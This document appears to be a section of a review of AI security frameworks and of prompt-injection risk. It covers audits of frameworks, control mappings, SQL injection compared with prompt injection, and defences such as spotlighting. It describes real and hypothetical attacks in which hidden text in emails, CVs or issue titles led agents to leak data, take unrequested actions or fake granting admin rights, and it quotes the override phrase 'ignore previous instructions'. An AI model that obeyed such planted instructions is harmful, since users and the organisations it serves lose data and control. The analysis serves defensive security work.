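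A second author independently coded a quarter of the papers. Agreement between the two coders ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was lowest on whether a defence had faced an adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues report no similar check on their framework ratings.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) has a shorter comparison. It rates Cisco's own framework, ATLAS, the NIST attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists and the AI industry's own guidelines as "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chain and attacks that use images or sound. Cisco's framework got "Yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's lists each got one "Yes" and the industry guidelines got none.

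An appendix explains the ratings in prose but gives no rule for telling a "Partial" from a "No". Several of the dimensions are also design principles of the Cisco framework, so documents built on other principles were bound to score lower. None of the dimensions measures whether a document offers controls or tests. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for not prescribing controls, but acknowledge that their own first release doesn't comprehensively match controls to its threats.

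Their list of attacks is still useful. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and places prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction under three separate objectives. A test report that cited these entries would avoid much of the confusion between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

Researchers can also check a taxonomy against real incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains and classifies 133 incidents recorded between May and November 2025, all of which fitted. This is a weak test, because almost any incident would fit domains as broad as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs". A more demanding test would have checked whether two people working separately put the same incident in the same domain.

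Misuse accounted for 81 of the incidents, or 61%. The misuse domain includes prompt injection and jailbreaking, but also deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, so the figure doesn't measure how common prompt injection is. Model extraction appears in two domains, as an adversarial attack and as a threat to intellectual property. Huwyler reports "coverage advantages" over ATLAS, OWASP and a European threat list but gives no numbers for them. The taxonomy is more original in tying each domain to types of loss, such as legal costs or damage to reputation, so that a company can estimate what an attack might cost. This could serve as the risk assessment method that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company.

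### Scoring a framework for weaknesses

The most quantitative study, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), audited NIST's AI RMF 1.0, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line for "security concerns", defined as recommendations or policies that could compromise security if implemented as written.

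Each researcher first worked alone. The team then compared findings, discarded concerns it could not agree on, and sorted the rest by root cause: an under-defined process, an ambiguous specification, a data vulnerability or an unenforceable control. It rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two into a risk score. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and the team kept those that at least three experts judged confirmed or plausible.

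The audit found 136 concerns, of which the largest group, 60, were under-defined processes. For example, the auditors objected that the NIST text does not define "acceptable limits", state how often "regular tracking" should happen, or give a test for when a system exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance. The researchers largely agreed on whether a passage raised a concern, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These findings are consistent with the absence of thresholds in the main frameworks, and they are the most dependable part of the study.

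The summary statistics are much less dependable. According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed", which sounds as if it misses about two thirds of known attacks. What the paper actually calculates is the share of the auditors' own concerns that they rated high or extremely high. A framework with a single concern would score 100% if that concern were serious. The published percentages also don't match the risk counts given elsewhere in the paper:

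| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Published gap | Gap recalculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

The recalculated figures for the three documents are nearly equal, so they don't support the claim that the ICO toolkit has by far the largest gap. One of the paper's tables also swaps the results for NIST and ALTAI.

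Two other metrics are poorly constructed. One, the Root Cause Vulnerability Score, is each root cause's share of a document's total risk score. These shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of root causes. ALTAI has three root causes, so its average is 0.33, while the other two documents have four and average 0.25. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* nonetheless presents the difference as evidence that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated.

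The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds the results. It is high when most concerns have the same root cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do. Squaring each root cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three published values: 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.29 for NIST. The index therefore measures how alike a document's flaws are, although the paper interprets it as a measure of how exposed a system is to attack.

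A line-by-line audit is also poorly suited to finding omissions, because an attack that a framework never mentions has no line to assess. The authors say that they did not account for concerns they might have missed. The incidents they use as illustrations include a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, a health insurer's data breach and a biased recruiting tool, but no prompt injection or model extraction. The audit also ended two months before NIST published its Generative AI Profile. The authors note that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant as security standards, and that problems arise when organisations rely on them as if they were.

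### Mapping attacks to controls

In the third method, the analyst starts with a known attack from a threat list, identifies the parts of a system it affects, matches existing controls to each part, and records the risk that would remain with all of those controls in place. The analyst can then see which parts have no control and, from the remaining risk, where existing controls are inadequate.

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), does this for about forty threats. Most of its threats come from ATLAS, and its controls come from SP 800-53. It divides a system into four elements: the environment, the AI platform (the application and AI software), the model, and the data used to train and tune the model. It identifies 100 controls that need particular attention in AI systems. It also contains questions for assessors to ask system owners, so an organisation can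 add AI to its existing assessment process.

The row for indirect prompt injection covers attacks like the fraudster's email to the retailer. Kressel and colleagues assign six controls, all to the AI platform:

- AC-6, Least Privilege
- AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting
- CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change
- SI-3, Malicious Code Protection
- SI-4, System Monitoring
- SI-10, Information Input Validation

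The cells for the environment, the model and the data are empty. In this report, "AI data" means training and tuning data, so an email that the assistant reads while working does not belong in the data cell.

The last step is to assess the residual risk. Prompts can come from any source the organisation doesn't control, so Kressel and colleagues concede that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be". They add that nobody can inspect a model's logic the way they can inspect ordinary software, and that innocent-looking prompts may exploit unknown flaws in it. By contrast, they expect little residual risk from attacks on the power supply if the organisation has planned properly. The method can therefore distinguish threats that ordinary controls mostly remove from threats that they only reduce.

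The table would help the retailer because an assessor using it would have to ask about hidden instructions in email, which SI-10 alone doesn't require. The manager who signs off the system would also see a written description of the residual risk. But the table doesn't estimate how large that risk is, so the manager can't tell whether one hostile email in ten would succeed or one in ten thousand. It also doesn't define what makes an email a valid input under SI-10, or include tests of whether the six controls reduce successful attacks.

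Useful advice is also scattered across rows. The row for direct prompt injection lists access enforcement, malicious code protection, monitoring and input validation, but not least privilege, and the report doesn't explain why. Least privilege also appears in a row on "excessive agency", meaning systems with more access or autonomy than they need. That row recommends human approval for actions too, which the prompt injection rows don't mention, so someone who looked up only prompt injection would miss it.

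Jailbreaking has no row of its own, and no row cites its ATLAS identifier. The description of direct prompt injection covers jailbreaking in substance, because it includes attempts to obtain harmful content and get past guardrails.

Kressel and colleagues cover model extraction under "model exposure", which includes both taking a trained model directly and gathering enough information to build an equivalent copy. They recommend 15 different controls across all four system elements, mostly to restrict access, protect stored and transmitted data, and record events. These controls suit weight theft well. The residual risk they identify is that details of the model may appear in public documents or escape "through authorized channels during routine use". A rival who collects answers through ordinary accounts is using an authorized channel, so much of what this report calls model extraction falls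 within that residual risk.

A separate row on insecure APIs comes closer. It lists the risk that attackers may use legitimate access to study how a model behaves, and its controls include protection against denial of service. Its residual risk is again that authorised users may abuse their access.

Kressel and colleagues also point out that many controls for a rented AI service are "hybrid", meaning that the supplier handles one part and the customer handles the other. The retailer would have to agree with its supplier on who monitors what, and record the agreement in its security plan. Otherwise, each could assume that the other was doing the monitoring.

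### Where the findings agree

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Amazon, IBM and Anthropic, reviewed the main frameworks but did not score them. Its *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) calls NIST's documents the strongest foundation for systematic risk management, but concludes that organisations that follow them know their risks yet often struggle to mitigate them. According to the review, ATLAS describes attacks well but lacks defensive playbooks, and security teams lose time reconciling terms where the frameworks overlap.

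The scored studies reach similar conclusions about NIST. Chang and colleagues find that its framework lacks the detail practitioners need day to day, and *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* attributes most of its concerns about the text to vague or incomplete instructions. Their agreement is convincing as a description of the framework but weaker as a criticism, since NIST kept it general on purpose and the studies are partly restating that decision as a finding. ATLAS does list mitigations, so the complaint about it can only be that they are not detailed enough to act on.

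Reviewers disagree about how easily organisations can apply OWASP's Top 10. CoSAI attributes the list's success to "actionable guidance" that organisations can use immediately against prompt injection, while Chang and colleagues find the list difficult to turn into controls. Neither group tested its opinion, for example by giving the list to several security teams and looking at what they built.

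Verdicts on jailbreaking depend on what each analysis counts as security. CoSAI excludes hateful content and the generation of malware or phishing messages from its scope, which removes most of what jailbreakers want. Chang and colleagues include harmful content, so they give ATLAS and OWASP a "No" for content safety. Zhou and colleagues credit ATLAS with a technique for jailbreaking. Chang's and Zhou's judgements are compatible because ATLAS names the attack without cataloguing the harmful material it produces, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

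The authors' interests matter too. CoSAI argues that enterprises "urgently need AI security products", and several of its contributors work for companies that sell them. It also calls for existing frameworks to converge instead of multiplying. One of the two leaders of the group behind the review worked at Cisco, which published another framework five months later, though it presented this as an attempt to unify the field. These interests don't make the criticisms wrong, but the most weight should go to findings that anyone can check against the text, such as a missing definition, and to those that show weaknesses in the authors' own work, such as the residual risks in MITRE's table.

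### Newer ways to assess a system

Gap analyses examine documents, but an organisation also has to find the gaps in its own system. Two proposals from 2026 try to turn general frameworks into an assessment that an organisation can carry out.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, a long-established method in which software designers consider six kinds of threat, by giving each kind an AI counterpart. For example, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains powers they shouldn't have, becomes bypassing a model's safety training. The assessor defines the scope, lists the assets, models the threats, looks for vulnerabilities, attacks the system and reports the results. A web tool blocks each phase until the assessor has completed the previous one.

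The researchers tried the method in an isolated test environment on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, because a model may respond differently to the same text, and two reviewers judged the responses. The attack success rate was 80%. It fell to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and placed the emails between markers that identified them as outside content.

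The trial shows that the procedure can lead an assessor to a real weakness and a partial remedy. It is weaker evidence of how much the remedy protects, because the test used a single small model, Llama-3-8b, and the paper doesn't describe any new attacks designed to get past the defences. Some of the percentages for individual attack types don't correspond to a whole number of the 30 runs per type, so they were probably rounded.

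The scoring also lacks a rule for converting a lower attack success rate into a lower risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Their likelihood scale depends on how much expertise an attacker needs and whether automated tools exist. After the fixes, they lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which moved the risk from "Critical" to "Medium", although attackers still had the same tools and expertise. A lower success rate is a good reason to lower the score, but another assessor might have chosen 3, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely on the analyst's judgement.

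The second proposal tries to remove that judgement from the final step. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that NIST's framework and similar guidance set expectations but provide no way to turn verifiable evidence into a reproducible result. It proposes ATLAS-aligned rules that a computer can evaluate, along with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. One such rule might fail any assistant that reads outside email and can also send out customer data without a person's approval. Two assessors with the same configuration files would then have to reach the same result, which SI-10 alone can't guarantee.

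Repeatability would be an improvement, especially for contracts and audits, but a repeatable rule can still be wrong. A rule that requires only that an input filter exists will pass a useless filter every time. Rules also work best on settled facts, such as which permissions an assistant has. Testers have to estimate how often a model follows hidden instructions from repeated trials, so a rule about this rate needs a threshold, which the main frameworks don't supply. STRIDE-AI leaves more to the assessor but includes a live attack on the system. A company could sensibly use rules to check permissions and live tests to check behaviour.

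### When has a penetration test succeeded?

In a conventional penetration test, testers succeed by breaking into something such as an account, a server or a confidential file. Prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction may not involve a break-in, because they use access that the attacker or the assistant already has. An assistant vulnerable to all three could therefore pass a test that counts only break-ins.

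CoSAI explains that penetration testers exploit flaws in code, while teams that test AI exploit patterns of behaviour. This difference also complicates the response to an attack, because there may be no infected machine to isolate and no hostile address to block. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat bypassing safety training as a gain in privilege, even though the attacker never takes control of a computer.

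Existing controls don't yet reflect this. In the list by Kressel and colleagues, the penetration testing control, CA-8, applies to the environment and the AI platform but not to the model or its data, and it doesn't appear in either row on prompt injection. It is also only in NIST's high baseline, so a retailer that rated its assistant as moderate wouldn't have to adopt it.

In the STRIDE-AI trial, an attack counted as successful if the model strayed from its intended scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. This definition includes failures that a search for break-ins would miss, but it gives an off-topic answer the same weight as a leak. That matters for one result, in which the chatbot read a malicious email, announced that it had given a customer administrator rights, and then printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. The paper says the model carried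 out the commands, but it describes no account system or database behind the chatbot. If there was none, the model followed the attacker's instructions but made up both the change in rights and the list.

Obedience and damage are worth reporting separately. Obedience shows that the defences against hidden instructions failed, which would still matter if the retailer later connected the assistant to real accounts. Damage depends on what the assistant can reach today. For prompt injection, the retailer could count how often the assistant attempts something that neither the company nor the user asked for, and how often it succeeds. For jailbreaking, it could count how often the assistant produces forbidden content and have a specialist judge whether that content would help anyone do harm.

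Model extraction needs a different measure because no single reply is a successful attack. The attacker uses thousands of acceptable answers to train a copy of the model, and success can be measured only by how well the copy performs. To test for extraction, the retailer would have to train such a copy and compare it with the original, or at least find out how many answers a group of ordinary accounts could collect before anyone noticed.

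## Why do controls built for conventional software not stop prompt injection?

The six controls that Kressel and colleagues assign to indirect prompt injection all come from a catalogue written for conventional software. Such controls assume that valid input has a definite form, that a request comes from whoever is logged in, that a flaw sits in a particular piece of code, and that a test that passes today will pass tomorrow. These assumptions are true of most programs, but none of them holds reliably when a language model decides what the software does next. The controls are still worth having, mainly because they limit how much harm a misled model can do.

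### The remedy for SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the retailer's site lets customers find their orders by typing in an email address. A careless developer might build the command by pasting whatever the customer types into a sentence that amounts to "find the orders belonging to this address". The database receives a single string of text and uses punctuation to separate the command from the address. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker types punctuation that ends the address early and then adds a command, perhaps one that lists every customer.

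A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The developer first sends the command with a placeholder for the email address, and the database fixes the command's structure before it receives any customer's text. The address arrives separately, and the database can only compare it with the addresses it holds. If an attacker enters a command instead, the database searches for a customer with that text as their email address and finds no match. This defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works just as well against new ones.

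In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to use parameterised queries throughout their products. Their alert, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*, said that cleaning up suspicious input instead was brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

SQL injection persists, but its remedy is known. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before, although David C describes it as now rare in websites. Both may be right, since a flaw can be rare among established sites and still appear often in newly reported vulnerabilities. An assessor who finds a query without parameters can tell the developer exactly what to change and later check that the change was made, whereas nobody can yet write an equivalent instruction for prompt injection.

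### The NCSC's argument

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published a comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection in December 2025 because many security professionals with web application experience assumed the two were alike. David C's example is a recruitment system that tells a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, much as happens in SQL injection.

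The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and values separately, so a developer can ensure that it treats a piece of text only as a value. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. The recruiter's software can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are just more text to predict from. Training the model to respect them helps, as does scanning for attacks. David C regards all these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be.

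Academic reviews mostly agree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats prompt injection as an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) adds that the models' ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes them both useful and vulnerable.

Strictly separating instructions from data would also limit what agents can do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this separation to a protection in modern processors that lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. Agents, however, often need to act on what they read. An agent asked to summarise a reported software fault may find a note that the fault depends on another one, and sensibly summarise both. An agent that refused all direction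 from the material it reads could not do this, or learn to use a new tool from its manual. Whether following such direction is helpful or harmful depends on where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task.

A model that scores CVs must let a CV's content affect the score, even if it ignores every instruction in the CV. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore expect that separating instructions from data, if anyone achieves it, will prevent a large share of prompt injections but not all of them.

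*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains a claim that may be true and no hidden command. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

The proof of this trade-off compares two situations that look the same to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has made it up. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must carry out the request with the same probability, *p*. It therefore carries out the fraudulent request with probability *p* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. For example, an agent that pays 90% of such claims will pay 90% of the forged ones, and an agent that pays 10% will refuse 90% of the genuine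 ones.

The proof does not establish that such pairs of situations always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the two situations no longer look alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but argue that attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims while each method of checking covers only some. The title of their paper overstates what the theorem proves. A company may well be able to check every claim that matters for a narrow job like paying travel refunds, but this is much harder for an assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence.

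### Input validation and blocklists

Input validation depends on specifying what valid input looks like. Nobody can do that for emails to a customer-service assistant, so the fraudster's email passes SI-10. Length limits and file-type restrictions still stop some attacks, and removing text that human readers can't see eliminates one way to hide malicious instructions.

Validation is more useful when applied to a model's output than to its input. If a model outputs a refund request, ordinary code can check the amount, order number and destination before any money moves. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which hidden text in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to leak secrets through a harmless-looking network command. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but had mistakenly exempted this one. The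 researchers suggest restricting the command to approved destinations, which is a form of conventional validation.

Blocklists depend on attacks having recognisable forms. Antivirus software can search for a known piece of malicious code because the code has to stay mostly intact to work. An attacker can reword an English instruction without limit, so David C warns against relying on filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

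Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much detectors depend on such phrases. They produced 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

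The test was deliberately hard. The emails contained none of the usual attack vocabulary, and the detectors were given only the email, without the user's instructions, which would have shown whether the claim was false. Detection works much better on ordinary attacks. In another test by the same researchers, a general-purpose model told to flag suspicious content caught about 90% of 4,300 injections written by people. A filter is therefore a reasonable way to catch copied or careless attacks and alert the security team, but the retailer can't assume that an email is safe because it passed.

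### Access control and the confused deputy

Access control assumes that the system is checking the rights of whoever made the request. This assumption can fail when one program acts on behalf of many people. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, which had permission to write to a directory of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output over a billing file, and it did. SC Media attributes this to confusion about whose authority the compiler was using, not to a fault in the compiler. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights tricks it into using its own privileges.

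The retailer's assistant is in the compiler's position. The fraudster isn't authorized to see the order database, but the assistant is. When the hidden text in the email prompts the assistant to look up other customers' orders, access control works as designed, and the database returns the records because the assistant's credentials are valid.

A programmer can fix a compiler like Hardy's by making it check whether the user who started it may write to the file. The operating system records who that user is. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they offer no such certainty about who made a request. The employee's request for a summary and the fraudster's request for customer records arrive in one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell who made each request, let alone whose rights should apply.

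Access control can still help if the model doesn't decide what it is allowed to do. David C passes on a rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes text from that party. A retailer's assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the retailer would let that stranger do.

Verifying where a message came from does not establish whether an agent should obey it. In December 2026, a developer found that an Alibaba Cloud service was responding to ordinary queries with a block of text addressed to AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included requests for the user's login name, the computer's public IP address, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use. The developer checked the connection and found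 a valid certificate for the provider's own domain.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts, described them as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the information. Still, a retailer that let its agents trust any authenticated supplier would have had no protection, because the message really did come from a genuine supplier.

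### Monitoring

Monitoring relies on attacks looking different from normal work. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI agents in supercomputing centres, explains why a hijacked agent is hard to detect. The agent has valid credentials and can send data out through the same encrypted channel it uses to reach its model, and conventional tools for detecting leaks and intrusions struggle to interpret that traffic.

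Sometimes the traffic doesn't cross the company's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect sensitive details from the user's inbox and send them to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have had no record of it.

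The retailer can make monitoring more useful by recording what the assistant does as well as what it reads. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so repeated failed attempts to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack.

### Patching

Patching is designed for flaws that a developer can locate and remove. Vendors have patched a number of prompt injection vulnerabilities, and customers are safer for it, but a patch usually blocks only one of the ways an injected prompt can cause harm. An indirect prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, became public in April 2026 as CVE-2026-21520. SC Media reports that the patch closed a specific path by which data could leave but did not fix the underlying problem. A path through a different tool would need its own patch.

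Companies manage patches largely by tracking CVE numbers, which vendors and others assign to individual flaws. Capsule Security, the firm that coordinated the disclosure, called it highly unusual to assign one to a prompt injection in an agent platform. If such assignments remain unusual, a company can patch every numbered flaw and get a clean scanner report while still running an assistant that follows instructions in emails from strangers.

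### Point-in-time testing

Many audits rely on a test carried out once a year or before a release. This assumes that behaviour is repeatable, but a language model's behaviour is only partly so. The same prompt can produce different responses because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. A tester who tried ten times would probably see no failures.

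Attackers also change their approach after each failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how often an incoming email could make an email assistant send a message when the user had told it only to read and summarise. With a fixed set of emails, this happened in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). They then gave a second model the assistant's system prompt and let it write and revise its own emails in up to three runs of 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

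Extra attempts explain only part of the difference, because the attacking model's first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases. Most of the successful emails made a permission invented by the sender look as if it came from the user. The best of them also worked unchanged on three other models, at rates between 63% and 93%. The models were current in the spring of 2026, and sending an unwanted reply is a mild harm, so the percentages are weak evidence of how dangerous any product on sale now is. The results do show the limits of a fixed test, since an assessor who had run only the first set of emails would have reported an almost perfect result.

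Fixed tests can still show whether a known weakness has come back, for instance after a supplier updates its model. They also suit the conventional code around the model. If the payment system rejects refunds above the limit during a test, it will keep rejecting them regardless of what the assistant reads.

### Why the same flaw can be trivial or grave

A misled model can do only what the software around it allows. David C suggests judging the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the recruitment system only produces a score for a recruiter to read, the hidden text gets an unsuitable candidate an interview. If the employer then connects the same model to its mailbox and personnel files so that it can arrange interviews, the same hidden text might expose every applicant's personal details.

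EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed a similar combination. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the attacker had to get an email in front of an assistant that could read the organisation's documents and had a way to send requests outside it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

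Cline, a company that makes a programming agent, was attacked in February 2026. It had set up a model to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on its GitHub page, and had let the model run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could put instructions in a report's title to run commands on the machine that processed it. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second program on users' computers without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the attacker reportedly obtained the credential through the prompt injection.

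The second program was legitimate software, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. About 4,000 people downloaded the altered version in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to an account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The same attack could have been very serious if the second program had been malicious.

The sorting process's permissions looked modest, because it could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that held the credentials and published new releases. An auditor who checked only a list of the model's official permissions would have missed this. To judge the severity of a prompt injection, auditors have to trace what the model can affect indirectly, through shared storage and other programs that trust its output.

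Few attacks of this kind have been recorded so far, but new tools may change that. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injection.

### Is it mainly a problem of permissions?

Some security engineers think the focus on the model is misplaced. They argue that most of the damage comes from software that gives a model too much power and then fails to check what it does, a problem conventional security has dealt with for decades. The security company Quarkslab gives the example of a medical assistant that leaks other patients' records. It blames the leak on tools that accept the model's output without checking it, rather than on the system prompt.

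Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) makes the same argument using an attack on Meta, in which outsiders took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official were among those defaced. The attackers had asked Meta's AI support assistant to add their own email address to someone else's account and then reset the password. Meta said another part of the system should have verified that the address belonged to the account's owner, but that this check never ran.

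The fix takes a couple of lines of ordinary code that compare the account with the logged-in user's identity and refuse the request if they don't match. Messages in the chat can't change that identity. Stack Overflow's article concludes that the failure was an ordinary engineering gap and that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts.

This is convincing for Meta, but the case is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because the assistant was apparently doing what its designers had set it up to do, and the attackers had no instructions to override. The flaw was a missing authorisation check, which is common in all kinds of software and ranks fourth on MITRE's 2025 list.

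Cline's experience supports the argument better, since it involved a real injection and a string of conventional failures. The model could run commands when it only needed to read and label reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, warned the company on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published the flaw on 9 February. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one, which left the attacker with a working credential eight days later. Handling any one of these competently would probably have prevented the release. Cline's remedies were also conventional. It removed the sorting process, kept shared storage away from publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived credentials with a safer method.

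The argument is harder to sustain for indirect injection. The check that would have protected Meta compares a request with the logged-in user's permissions. In the retailer's case, that user is an honest employee who is allowed to look up orders and send emails. The fraudster's instructions arrive through the employee's session, so the check approves them. In reply to those who blame configuration, the training organisation SANS argues that an agent becomes a confused deputy because of how it works, even when it is configured correctly.

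The 11 attacks on agents that Christodorescu and colleagues analysed give a rough idea of how much protection better permissions would offer. They judged that 6 of the attacks broke the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs. All 11 broke the principle of secure information flow, which governs where information and instructions may travel once a program has legitimate access to them. The researchers chose and classified the cases themselves, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general. But the cases still show that an agent can have suitable permissions and cause a leak.

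A programming agent may need a secret key to upload software to one particular server. Access control can only decide whether the agent gets the key, and once the agent has it, hidden instructions may lead it to send the key somewhere else. To prevent that, the system would have to track the key as it passes through the model, and no one has a precise way to do so. Any part of a model's output may depend on any part of its input, so a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes as if it contained the key. Before long, every output is restricted and the agent can do nothing useful.

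Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's needs change with each request. It needs write access to post a comment on a fault report, but only read access to summarise the same report. A model or the user has to work out the right permissions each time from a request in plain English. A model doing this can be misled just as the agent can, and many users will approve whatever the agent asks for.

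A company that gives its assistant excessive access should fix that before it buys a detector, and an auditor can check the result with existing methods. But conventional controls can't remove the risk that comes with the access an assistant needs for its job. The retailer can cap refunds and allow them only to the card that paid for the order, which would stop a fraudster from diverting other people's money. The fraudster might still talk the assistant into refunding a parcel that had arrived on time, because the assistant's job is to decide such cases. David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting residual risk, and to consider not using a language model where they couldn't tolerate that risk.

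## Which controls have been proposed for prompt injection, and how well do they work?

If prompt injection is a lasting residual risk, as David C argues, companies still need controls to reduce it. Developers can make the model less likely to follow planted text by marking the text, training the model to give it less weight, or scanning it for attacks. Other controls limit what happens when the model does follow planted text, through narrower permissions, human approval or a design that prevents the text from determining the assistant's actions. Models became much harder to mislead during 2026, but testers still succeed too often for a company to rely on the model alone. Limiting the consequences protects more reliably, but rules out some of the work people want assistants to do.

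### Marking untrusted text

The simplest control is to show the model which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, all developed at Microsoft. Delimiting means putting special symbols before and after an outside document and telling the model to obey nothing between them. Datamarking replaces the spaces in the document with a symbol such as a caret, so that the whole text is marked. Encoding converts the document into a standard code such as base64, which a capable model can read but looks nothing like an ordinary request.

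Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents with variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo in the system prompt not to obey the document made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model was summarising, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not lower performance on four standard language tests, but encoding caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to make many more mistakes, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models.

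These results come from 2023 models and one crude attack. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), marking works mostly by breaking up the wording of the attack, so the model receives unfamiliar tokens and is less likely to read them as a command. The model may not have learned anything about who wrote the text. The defence would therefore probably work poorly in some languages, which matters to a retailer with customers in several countries.

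### Training models to rank instructions

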